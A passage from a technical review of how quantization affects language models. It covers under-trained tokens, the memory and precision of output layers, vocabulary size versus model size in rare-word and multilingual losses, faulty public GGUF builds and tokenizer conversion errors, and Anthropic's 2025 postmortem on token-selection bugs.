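| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, yet OLMo has almost 18 times as many under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX's developers built the tokenizer from the model's training text, while OLMo's developers reused it with different text. Command R+ has one of the largest vocabularies and one of the lowest counts of under-trained tokens, but its count leaves out over 1,400 emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produces. Its output layer may therefore contain more vulnerable rows than the table shows.

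Land and Bartolo conclude that, besides vocabulary size, the most important factor is whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on similar text. This fits the evidence on silencing, whose immediate cause appears to be tokens that were very rare in the model's training text. A larger vocabulary has room for more of them. But under-trained tokens are not always silenced. Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 Medium, while Pappalardo found no silenced tokens in the smallest GPT-2 at 4 bits.

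A controlled test, which nobody appears to have run, would train the same model on the same text with vocabularies of several sizes, first with only well-used entries and then with unused ones added. Rounding the output layers would then show whether vocabulary size or unused entries matter.

### Why the vocabulary takes up so much of a small model

A more certain drawback of a larger vocabulary is that it adds rows to the output layer. As rows get longer, the output layer grows in proportion to their length, but the weights in each block grow roughly with its square. Larger models usually also have more blocks. The vocabulary therefore takes up a larger share of the weights in small models than in large ones.

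| Model | Tokens × row length | Weights in the matrix | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daedalus-150M | 49,152 × 768 | 38 million | 23% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,144 × 1,152 | 302 million | about 30% |
| Llama 3 405B | 128,000 × 16,384 | 2.1 billion | about 0.5% |

In *Daedalus-150M*, Koutsiaris (2026) considers his own model's vocabulary too large. He had adopted an existing model's tokenizer for a plan he later dropped. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have freed about 13 million weights for the rest of the network.

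Many small models also use the output layer's matrix to look up the vectors of the tokens they read. Gemma 3 does this, as *A Method for Layer Bit-Width Allocation in LLM Quantization* (2026) describes. Sharing the matrix avoids storing a second copy, but the compressed matrix must then serve both purposes.

The vocabulary matrix takes up a larger share of a model's memory if a developer compresses everything else. In Llama-3.2-1B, the matrix has about 263 million weights, which take up 0.53 gigabytes at 16 bits. The other 970 million or so weights need only 0.49 gigabytes at 4 bits. The matrix then accounts for 52 percent of the model's memory, a figure that Safronov (2026), in *A Layer Importance Metric for Quantization*, cites from earlier work.

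Safronov measured how this affects file size and speed in Gemma 3 1B. With all the main matrices at 8 bits, the file was 1,069 megabytes and the model generated 95 tokens per second after a short prompt. Keeping the shared matrix at 16 bits increased the file to 1,352 megabytes and reduced the speed to 76 tokens per second. Generation slows because the program has to read the whole output layer from memory for every new token, whereas the input lookup needs only one row.

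### How many bits the output layer needs

Developers often accept the memory use of a 16-bit output layer because no later layer can reduce an error in the logits, whereas later blocks can reduce errors in the internal state. In *ARCHead*, Kocabay, Akkuş and Yüksel (2026) inspected builds of Qwen3-8B made with AWQ and bitsandbytes and found that each contained a 16-bit output layer of about 1.2 gigabytes.

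They then compressed only that layer. Perplexity rose by 1.7 percent at 8 bits, by 15 percent with plain rounding to 4 bits, and by about 1 percent with GPTQ at 4 bits. Their own method stores a 4-bit matrix and a small correction fitted to the directions that internal states most often take. It reduced the layer to about a quarter of its original size and raised perplexity by 0.7 percent.

Output layers differ widely in how well they tolerate rounding. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) rounded the output layers of seven models to 4 bits and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the KL divergence from the original for five of these models. The shifted versions use a technique proposed in the paper.

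| Model | Plain rounding | Plain, shifted | GPTQ | GPTQ, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-1.7B | 2.13 | 0.143 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.23 | 0.351 | 0.158 | 0.059 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 1.12 | 0.531 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Gemma 4's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens is one of the largest in use, but quantization damaged its output layer the least. So vocabulary size alone can't determine how many bits the output layer needs.

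Part of the damage depends on which of many equivalent sets of output weights is rounded. Subtracting the same vector from every row lowers all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the new rows round differently. Kadav and colleagues tried subtracting various multiples of the average row and kept the one that gave the lowest KL divergence on a separate set of texts.

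On Phi-4-mini, the best shift more than doubled the total squared error in the logits but cut the KL divergence by about 70 percent. Most of the extra error fell on very unlikely tokens, while the errors on likely tokens shrank. Similarly, at 8 bits, a large change to a silenced token's row has no visible effect because the model would not have chosen that token anyway.

A shift might also prevent some collisions. Subtracting (0.30, 0.30) from the two rows in the earlier example leaves (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0), and a grid with a separate scale for each row would keep them distinct. But Kadav and colleagues did not count silenced tokens, so this is a guess. Their technique also needs to be checked in each language. With plain rounding, a shift chosen on English text reduced BLOOM's KL divergence in English, French and Spanish but increased it by 67 percent in Arabic and 13 percent in Hindi.

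Task scores have changed less than these divergences might suggest. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested whether models could recall information when similar, older information interfered. Rounding the output layer to 4 bits, in addition to the other layers, did not detectably change accuracy in three models. *FlashHead* (Tranheden, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding only the output layer of Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits lowered its score on a set of reasoning tasks slightly, from 38.1 to 36.9 percent.

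Deleting rows also shrinks the output layer, but it deliberately prevents the model from choosing the tokens those rows represent. Tranheden and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.2-1B that kept only 64,000 of its 128,256 tokens. Given the same internal states, its top choice matched the original's 99 percent of the time on English instructions and mathematics problems, but only 51 percent of the time on multilingual text. Their own method keeps every token but sorts them into 8,016 groups, and calculates logits only for tokens in the most promising groups. Its top choice matched the original's 97 percent of the time on the multilingual text, and the output layer ran almost five times as fast.

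## Comparisons across models, words and languages: does the tokenizer predict the damage?

A tokenizer with a small vocabulary usually cuts a rare word like "pusillanimous" into more pieces than one with a large vocabulary. If a model understands a word better when it is a single token, models with smaller vocabularies should lose more of their rare words under compression. Singh and colleagues call this the fragmentation hypothesis. Their October 2026 paper, *Saying, Not Knowing*, appears to contain the only direct test of it, and they found no support for it.

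### Writing a word and knowing what it means

Singh and colleagues tested 27 models from 13 families, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights and vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. They used public GGUF builds from Ollama and Unsloth. They tested each model on the same 429 rare English words, such as "gasconade" and "recondite". The median word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of text.

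Each word went through two tests. In the first, the model had to write three sentences containing the word, which was supplied in the prompt. A reply passed if the word appeared, even if the model misused it. In the second, the model had to define the word in one sentence, with greedy decoding. A program checked each definition against a list of about seven accepted synonyms or phrases. It rejected some correct definitions that a language model judge accepted, but the two methods' estimates of how much each build had lost differed by only 2.5 percentage points on average.

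The most compressed builds use the Q2_K format, which stores about 2.6 bits per weight. Of the 27 models, 26 had such a build, and their results fell into three groups. The table gives changes relative to each model's least compressed file, usually the 16-bit one.

| Result at about 2.6 bits | Models | Replies containing the word | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 3 | −98 to −100% | −97 to −100% |
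| Definitions badly damaged | 8 | +17 to −37% | −20 to −67% |
| Mostly intact | 15 | +2 to −5% | +2 to −14% |

The unusable builds were Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-3B. The middle group contains all seven models below 2 billion weights that have a Q2_K build, plus Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion. The 17 percent gain came from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which had started to repeat the required word mechanically.

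For example, Granite-4.0-H-1B, an IBM model from the middle group, correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song at 16 bits, but its Q2_K build replied that "dirge" might be a misspelling of "dire". The Q2_K build still included the word in every reply in the first test, in sentences such as "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

Defining a word is harder than copying it, so damage of any kind might show up in definitions first. To check this, Singh and colleagues also gave eleven of the models 100 common words to define. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 12 percent of its common-word definitions and 44 percent of its rare ones. Llama-3.2-1B lost 30 and 61 percent. All eight models below 2 billion weights lost a larger share of rare-word definitions than common-word ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

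The damage therefore depends on the word as well as the task. But rare words appear less often in the training data, and the tokenizer tends to split them into more pieces, so either could explain this result.

The first test offers weak evidence that a compressed model is unlikely to begin a word correctly and finish it wrongly. Many of the 429 words must take several tokens, yet the 15 mostly intact builds wrote the required word in 90 to 99 percent of replies. The evidence is weak because copying a word from the prompt is easier than producing it unprompted.

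### Vocabulary size against model size

Singh and colleagues left out the three unusable builds and ranked the other 23 by the share of definitions they kept. The ranking was almost unrelated to vocabulary size (rank correlation 0.12, p = 0.59) but strongly related to the number of weights (0.72, p = 0.0001). Models with larger vocabularies in this sample also tended slightly to have more weights. After adjusting for that, the partial correlation with vocabulary size is about −0.05, which is practically zero.

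Singh and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that share a tokenizer. The four Qwen2.5 models in the table have the same vocabulary of 152,000 tokens.

| Model | Correct definitions at 16 bits | At about 2.6 bits | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 54% | −20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | 29% | −67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 0% | −100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 87% | −4% |

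Among models that share one tokenizer, the loss ranges from 4 to 100 percent, so something else must cause most of that variation. Size alone doesn't explain it either, because the 1.5-billion-weight model lost far more than the smallest one. In five of the six families that had several sizes on one tokenizer, the largest model did better than the smallest. In the sixth, Ministral-3, none of the models lost much.

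The damage seems to depend on how many weights a model stores rather than how many it uses for each token. LFM2-8B-A1B stores 8.3 billion weights but uses only about 1.5 billion per token. It lost 9 percent of its definitions, while ordinary models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights lost 30 to 67 percent. A second model of this type, from the Granite family, lost none, although its baseline was already an 8-bit file. These are only two models, but the pattern makes sense if models with more weights store rare knowledge more redundantly.

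### How much this test can rule out

The test is good evidence against a strong version of the fragmentation hypothesis, in which vocabulary size largely determines the damage, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. With 23 builds, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.12 runs from about −0.3 to 0.5. The models also differ in architecture, training data and training method, any of which could hide an effect of the tokenizer.

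Vocabulary size is also a poor measure of how finely a tokenizer splits English words, since many of the entries may cover other languages. Singh and colleagues used the published vocabulary sizes and did not count the pieces in each word. They also tested only English, which tokenizers split least.

A better test would take little work, because the results for every word and the tokenizers are public. Someone could count how many tokens each of the 429 words takes in each model, then check whether words split into more tokens lost their definitions more often than equally rare words split into fewer. Comparing words within one model would remove the differences between models.

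Results also vary between builds of the same model. Ollama's Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61 percent of its definitions, and Unsloth's lost 44 percent. At Q4_K_M, Unsloth's lost 5 percent and Ollama's gained 2 percent. These gaps can't come from the tokenizer, and quantization may not account for all of them. With the two providers' 16-bit files, 82 and 84 percent of the definitions were correct, but only 63 of the 429 matched word for word. The files probably differed in how they were prepared or prompted, even before compression.

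Those 63 matching definitions also show that two models can define words almost equally well while wording nearly every definition differently, so the test reveals little about divergence. Singh and colleagues measured lost knowledge, mostly at compression levels where small models break down. At Q4_K_M, none of the 27 models with at least 1 billion weights lost a significant number of definitions, but they may well have worded many of them differently. The finding that vocabulary size has no visible effect therefore applies to damage at 2.6 bits and doesn't show whether the tokenizer affects token flips at 4 bits.

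### Programming tokens in one model

Token probabilities bear more directly on divergence. In *Compressed Code*, Siniaev, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2026) measured them in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model. They gave the model no prompt and added up the probability it assigned to two kinds of first token. The first kind was 276 programming keywords, such as "import" and "def", and the second was tokens with symbols common in code, such as brackets, hashes and repeated spaces.

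| Build | Keywords | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| Q8_0 | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| Q4_K_S | 12.3% | 28.0% |
| Q4_0 | 8.7% | 33.5% |
| Q3_K_S | 9.5% | 41.5% |
| Q2_K | 9.0% | 42.5% |

The 8-bit build stayed very close to the original. The two 4-bit builds moved in opposite directions, so the recipe mattered as well as the number of bits. In the Q2_K build, symbols gained 12.6 percentage points of probability, so the total variation at this position was at least 0.126.

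Siniaev and colleagues regard the Q4_K_S result as an improvement, because too many symbols can lead to loops of meaningless characters. But a higher chance of starting with a keyword doesn't show that the model writes better code, and if the goal is fidelity, any shift is a departure from the original. The measurement also covers only one position with no context, which is unusual for a model. The comparison shows that compression affects some kinds of token more than others, but it can't link this to how the tokenizer splits text, because all the builds share one tokenizer.

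### Losses across languages

Comparing languages offers a stronger contrast than comparing English words, since a tokenizer may use several times as many tokens for one language as for another. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison. They quantized four multilingual models with 8 to 103 billion weights. At 4 bits, the largest model's scores on automatic tests fell by 0.3 percent in French and 1.7 percent in Japanese. Human raters, who compared pairs of answers to realistic prompts, put the drop at 16.6 percent in French and 16.0 percent in Japanese.

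The gap between the automatic and human results became the best-known finding, but the two percentages measure different things. Raters may prefer the original's answer most of the time even when that answer is only slightly better, and Marchisio and colleagues encouraged them to avoid ties. The comparison between languages is more informative about the tokenizer. Languages in non-Latin scripts lost more on automatic tests, 1.9 percent against 0.7 percent for Latin-script languages in the largest model. But human raters saw as large a drop in French as in Japanese.

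Newer measurements at 3 bits show much larger gaps between languages. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), rounding Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits multiplied its perplexity by 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic. Perplexity rose only a little more in French and Spanish than in English. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern.

These figures correspond to a rise in loss per token of 0.30 nats in English and 1.47 in Arabic, almost five times as much. Because perplexity is averaged over tokens, a larger number of tokens per word can't by itself explain the gap. Splitting Arabic words into smaller pieces could make each prediction more fragile, but so could the original model being worse at Arabic.

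Translation results suggest that the model's weaker grasp of some languages is the cause. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested five models on translation between English and 55 other languages, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. When they quantized Qwen3-8B to a 2-bit GGUF format, translations from English into Japanese and French lost about 2 points, while those into Bengali and Malayalam lost about 17. They concluded that models lose more in languages they handled worse before quantization.

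This rule has exceptions. At 4 bits with AWQ, Qwen3-1.7B lost 5.4 points in Bengali but only 1.5 in Zulu, its weakest language of the six that Marie and Fujita report in detail. The model may have had little ability in Zulu to lose, since it scored only 27.3 before quantization. COMET scores are also not on the same scale in every language, as Marie and Fujita warn, so a 17-point drop in Bengali is not necessarily eight times as bad as a 2-point drop in French.

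Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, attributes some of these gaps to the tokenizer. He rounded four small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models to 4 bits without calibration and tested them in eight languages on questions with ten answer options. The table gives the scores before and after rounding for four of the languages.

| Model | English | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
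| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.3 → 52.4 | 51.4 → 44.7 | 36.9 → 36.2 | 49.2 → 44.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.5 → 61.2 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 56.8 → 52.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 50.3 → 44.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 66.0 → 66.2 | 61.2 → 62.8 | 55.4 → 52.7 | 3.6 → 1.5 |

Soualhi attributes the collapse of Qwen 3.5 2B in Russian to a tokenizer that splits Cyrillic text into too many tokens, so that errors build up over longer sequences. He did not measure how many tokens it produces. The larger Qwen model, which presumably has the same tokenizer, gained slightly in Russian. The two Gemma models also differ in Arabic, where the larger one lost 11.4 points and the smaller one lost 0.7.

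Guessing would score 10 percent on this test, so a score of 7.5 or 1.0 suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer, and Soualhi found invalid replies in the logs. Such scores are a poor measure of how well the model still handles Russian or Hindi. Silenced tokens are unlikely to explain the language gaps, because in Pappalardo's count at 8 bits they were never the correct next token in any of 34 languages.

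### Tokens per word or training data?

A language with little text on the web usually has both a poorly fitted tokenizer and a poorly trained model. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on questions from five subjects in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. Twelve of these links remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and in those, each additional token per word was associated with accuracy 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower. Lundin and colleagues did not study compression, and they say they can't separate the effect of tokens per word from that of the amount of training data.

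Separating the two requires training models for the purpose. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) varied how much text from each language went into building the tokenizer, but kept the mixture for training the model fixed. It measured the result in bits per byte, the prediction loss for a fixed amount of text, which allows a fair comparison between tokenizers.

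A tokenizer built only from English did more harm than any other single change. But giving languages with little data a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer did not help them. When the researchers raised those languages to an equal share, prediction loss on them got worse. When the researchers instead gave the largest shares to the languages with the least training data, loss again rose most for languages with little data.

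A larger share gives a language more vocabulary entries of its own and should reduce its tokens per word. If the model then sees too little text to learn those entries well, the shorter sequences may not make up for it. This explanation is a guess, but the result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which fewer tokens per word always makes a model stronger. The experiment involved no quantization, so it can't show whether quantization would also damage the weaker models more.

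The compression recipe can also favor some languages, because developers often choose English sample text for GPTQ and AWQ. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that a multilingual mixture gave lower perplexity than samples in English, French, Swahili, Chinese or isiXhosa. The language of the sample text matters mainly at very low precision. When Marie and Fujita switched from English to Bengali sample text for Llama-3.1-8B, translation scores changed by at most 0.2 points at 4 bits, but the Bengali text helped at 2 bits.

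A correction applied after rounding can also help. The language-specific method in *Language-Conditional Dequantization* recovered 70 to 83 percent of the lost perplexity in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean without changing the tokenizer. Most of the damage in those languages must therefore be avoidable with the existing tokens, although better tokens might have prevented some of it.

### Method, training schedule and other rivals

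Model size is the best-supported alternative to the tokenizer as an explanation for the damage. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues also found that larger models held up better at 3 bits, but this advantage vanished at 2 bits. Singh and colleagues still saw it clearly at Q2_K, which is less coarse than a true 2-bit format.

The quantization method can matter as much as model size. Zhou and colleagues applied four methods to several models of similar size. The table shows the share of above-chance performance that remained at 3 bits. The SpQR method keeps higher precision for the weights most sensitive to rounding.

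| Model | Vocabulary | Plain rounding | AWQ | GPTQ | SpQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 60.0% | 72.6% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,000 | 39.3% | 73.4% | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,000 | 40.0% | 83.9% | 82.3% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 152,000 | 37.9% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 91.2% |

The apparent effect of vocabulary size can reverse or disappear depending on the compression method. With plain rounding, a large vocabulary appears to make a model more fragile, which is the opposite of the fragmentation hypothesis. With AWQ, the model with the smallest vocabulary did worst. With SpQR, all four models were within about 3 points of each other.

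Newer models have also usually had far more training than older ones such as Llama 2. Some earlier researchers concluded that more training data makes a model harder to quantize. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that much of this effect comes from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training, which improves the model.

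Researchers quantized hundreds of versions of open models saved during training. The models had up to 32 billion weights and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the error from 4-bit quantization rose early in training, stayed fairly flat for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the learning rate began to fall.

Other things change along with the learning rate during a released model's training, so its effect can't be isolated from that history alone. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore also trained small models, each with 160 million weights, on about 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. All ended with a similar quantization error. In another comparison, a higher peak learning rate led to a smaller error at about the same full-precision quality. Averaging several versions from one training run also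 helped, and at 3 bits the averaged model did better than any of the versions trained with a falling learning rate.

In even smaller models, with 70 million weights, the quantization error still grew with more data, though more slowly than under the schedule used in earlier work. The researchers suggest that a low learning rate leaves the weights where small changes raise the loss more steeply. They measured this steepness and found that it rose along with the quantization error, but they present the causal link as a hypothesis.

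Two models of the same size can differ in how much compression damages them because of choices that developers seldom connect with compression. This matters for the tokenizer question because comparisons of released models rarely control for those choices. Singh and colleagues could not control for them either, because most developers don't publish enough detail about how they trained their models.

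### The missing experiment

The direct way to settle the question is to compress models that differ only in their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 such models for *TokSuite*, using the same architecture, training settings and mixture of text. Tokens shared between vocabularies started from the same vectors. The vocabularies range from 259 entries, for a tokenizer that works on single bytes, to more than 256,000. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these models after quantization.

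*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the question of whether compression erodes the advantage that models get from a tokenizer designed for Bangla, and reports finding no earlier work on it.

A basic version of the experiment would round all 14 models to 4 bits with the same method and compare each one with its own original, first on fixed text and then in free generation. The results would have to be measured per byte of text, not per token, because token length depends on the tokenizer. The amounts of training text that Altıntaş and colleagues report imply that a token covers 1 byte on average with the byte-level tokenizer and about 4.7 bytes with Gemma 2's. A flip rate of 1 percent per token would therefore mean one flip in 100 bytes for the first model and one in about 470 bytes for the second.

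Differences in the size of the vocabulary matrices complicate the comparison. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that the 14 models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion weights, although the layers between input and output are the same size. An experimenter could compress each model twice, first keeping the vocabulary matrices at 16 bits and then quantizing them too. The first round would show the effect of how the tokenizer cuts text, and the difference between the rounds would show the effect of rounding the matrices.

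The models also trained on different amounts of text. Each saw about 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four more models on equal amounts of text as a check, and those could serve the same purpose here. The original models' average scores also differ by up to 5 percentage points. A weaker model might have more uncertain predictions and flip more often for that reason alone.

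With one model per tokenizer, chance differences between training runs would be hard to rule out. A rank correlation over 14 models has to reach about 0.54 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect a large effect of vocabulary size but would easily miss a small one. The VISTA models, a second set described in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, vary the tokenizer at several model sizes and could be used to replicate the experiment.

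The TokSuite models would also help to separate the effect of tokens per word from that of training data. Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi each made up 15 billion tokens of the training mixture, but the tokenizers split these languages very differently. One could therefore check whether compression harms a model more in Turkish when its tokenizer splits Turkish words into more tokens. If splitting words into more tokens increases divergence, the byte-level model should diverge from its original after fewer bytes than the other models do, and the gap should be widest in languages that the other tokenizers cover well. If all 14 models diverge after roughly the same number of bytes, the extra tokens are probably too predictable to matter.

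## Observation of released and served models

Observing released and served models shows which differences occur in practice, but the causes are harder to identify than in an experiment. When people download a compressed model, someone else has already chosen the rounding method, conversion software and chat settings. People who use a model over the internet usually can't see what those choices were.

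### How widely people use compressed models

Pappalardo counted downloads from the Hugging Face Hub up to November 2026 for five models and their quantized versions.

| Model | Downloads of the original | Downloads of quantized versions | Quantized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 982.5 million | 0.3 million | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 112.1 million | 10.1 million | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 245.9 million | 33.7 million | 12% |
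| Qwen2.5-7B | 219.1 million | 56.1 million | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 170.9 million | 55.9 million | 25% |

About 40 percent of the quantized downloads were GGUF files. The quantized counts are too low because they include only repositories that name the original model. They also leave out Ollama's separate library, where Singh and colleagues found more than 81 million downloads of Llama 3.2 alone.

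Download counts indicate use only roughly, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times and a single downloaded file may serve thousands of people. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet scan that found 155,423 publicly reachable Ollama servers, but such scans miss models on private laptops.

### How closely public builds match one recent model

Migdał's blog post *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?* compares the 16-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with more than 20 public builds. The 16-bit file is 54.7 gigabytes and the smallest build is 9.6. The post doesn't report how many positions he compared.

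The 29-gigabyte Q8_0 build had the same top token as the original at 99.3 percent of positions, and agreement fell as the files got smaller. Even at a flip rate of 0.7 percent, half of all greedy answers would diverge by about token 99 if flips were evenly spread.

Migdał also sampled a token independently from each model at temperature 1. Tokens from two copies of the 16-bit model matched only 48.5 percent of the time, and most builds matched the original at close to that rate until about 3 bits. This measure is a poor test of fidelity because a compressed model that puts too much probability on the top token can match the original more often than a second copy of the original does. The chance of a match is the sum of p(v) × q(v) over the vocabulary, where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities the two models assign to token v.

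With greedy decoding, the 16-bit model used about 4,300 tokens to write image code for a pelican on a bicycle, and one 4-bit build used 9,600. The pictures differed, but not in any clear order of quality. Migdał then had each build draw five pelicans, and another language model judged them in pairs with the build names hidden. Its judgments didn't reliably rank the builds from 16 down to 4 bits. The smallest 2-bit build lost about 19 of 20 comparisons against an average build.

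On 120 competition mathematics problems, the original model solved 70.8 percent. The 13.8-gigabyte Q3_K_M build solved 73.3 percent, but Q3_K_S, only 1.2 gigabytes smaller, solved 54.2 percent. Builds with a KL divergence below 0.05 scored close to the original, and all builds above 0.08 scored lower. Migdał chose these cutoffs after seeing the results, so they may not apply to other models. They fit Nikolić and colleagues' finding that KL divergence can identify badly damaged builds but can't rank the good ones.

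### Public builds that don't work

A few public builds hardly work. In August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 builds from Ollama's official library, which were all the eligible builds of up to 8 gigabytes from 15 model families that can write code. Seven solved at most six of 164 programming problems. All seven were among the 48 builds that compress models of at most 4 billion weights to 2 or 3 bits.

Patodiya first reported most of these files as faulty conversions, then rebuilt five of them from the original weights and found that every weight matrix matched. The files had been made correctly by plain rounding, without the importance matrix that llama.cpp can use to protect the weights that matter most on sample text. Adding an importance matrix raised the number of problems solved by the Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 0 to between 106 and 113. The library's 4-bit build solved 132. The working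 and failing builds had the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer did not cause the failures.

The same plain recipe left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B usable, so the recipe alone doesn't predict failure. One of the five rebuilt files is the Phi-3.5 build that Singh and colleagues had found unusable. With an importance matrix, Phi-3.5 solved up to 37 problems at this level, half as many as at 4 bits, so its collapse was partly due to the recipe and not just to a limit on how far the model can be compressed.

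### When conversion changes the tokens

Converting a model to another file format can change how the software splits text into tokens, even if every weight stays the same. Before byte-pair encoding merges anything, a pre-tokenizer cuts the text into chunks such as words, numbers and runs of spaces, and merges happen only inside a chunk. Two programs with the same vocabulary and merge rules can therefore produce different tokens if their pre-tokenizers differ.

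Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* gives an example from Mistral Small 3.1. The input is the word "The" in single quotation marks.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Token IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own | ' + The + ' | 1039, 1784, 1039 |
| Hugging Face copy | ' + T + he + ' | 1039, 1084, 1268, 1039 |

The copy's rule for English contractions ignored capitalization. When an apostrophe came before "The", the rule treated 'T as the ending of a word like "don't" and split "The" in two. Mistral found differences in fewer than 1 percent of tokens. Compression did not cause the error, so a tester who used the copy would have had some wrong tokens even with the original model.

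A similar fault affected many compressed builds of Llama 3 in 2024. GGUF files didn't record which pre-tokenizer a model needed, so llama.cpp used a default. Patodiya quotes the developers as saying that the default was wrong "in almost all cases". llama.cpp's fix, *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (2024), added a field for the pre-tokenizer, a rule for Llama 3 and a more prominent warning for old files. The warning, which the user smcleod posted in *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, said that quality would be degraded and that users should consider regenerating the model. Updating llama.cpp didn't add the missing field to files already published.

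The developers identified the cause by comparing tokens, but the record doesn't measure how much the fault changed Llama 3's answers. Patodiya's census found that 26 of the 305 Ollama builds still lacked the field in August 2026. Twelve of these were builds of deepseek-coder-1.3B, a small programming model, and 6 to 8 percent of their prompt tokens were wrong, mostly in indentation and spacing. The 16-bit build solved only 16 of 164 problems, so rounding can't explain the failure. On a shorter test, 59 percent of the deepseek-coder builds' answers were not valid code, and about half of those had faulty indentation.

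The wrong tokens seem to have caused this damage, but Patodiya leaves the cause open because the other 14 builds without the field worked, including a larger model from the same family. Running the same weights with the correct pre-tokenizer would show whether the tokens caused it.

A missing chat template, the text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, caused a clearer failure. Two community builds of deepseek-coder-6.7B had no template, so Ollama used a generic one. With the same files and the right template, one build solved 98 problems instead of 16, and the other solved 101 instead of 18.

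Conversion faults have continued to appear. A later llama.cpp fix, *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens*, corrected how Gemma and Gemma 2 split HTML tags and repeated spaces, and again required people to reconvert the models. In April 2026, llama.cpp developers proposed fixes for Gemma 4, including one to add the token that marks the start of a text.

These cases show that the tokenizer can make a compressed build diverge, but not that it makes rounding errors worse, because the faults would have the same effect at 16 bits. The usual KL test can also miss them. If a tester compares the 4-bit file with a 16-bit GGUF file converted from the original, both files produce the same wrong tokens and may agree almost perfectly.

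### Faults in token selection at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the reports to three overlapping faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers and at its peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two changed which tokens the models produced.

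A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and some code contained syntax errors. Anthropic found the problem and reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining fault began with a mismatch in precision. The models computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the selection. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. When engineers removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a second error, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely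 wrong results, depending on batch size and model configuration.

A small numerical error normally changes only choices between nearly tied tokens. Here, the selection step could discard the most likely token even when it was much more likely than any other. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more operations to 32 bits.

The error was hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and adding debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

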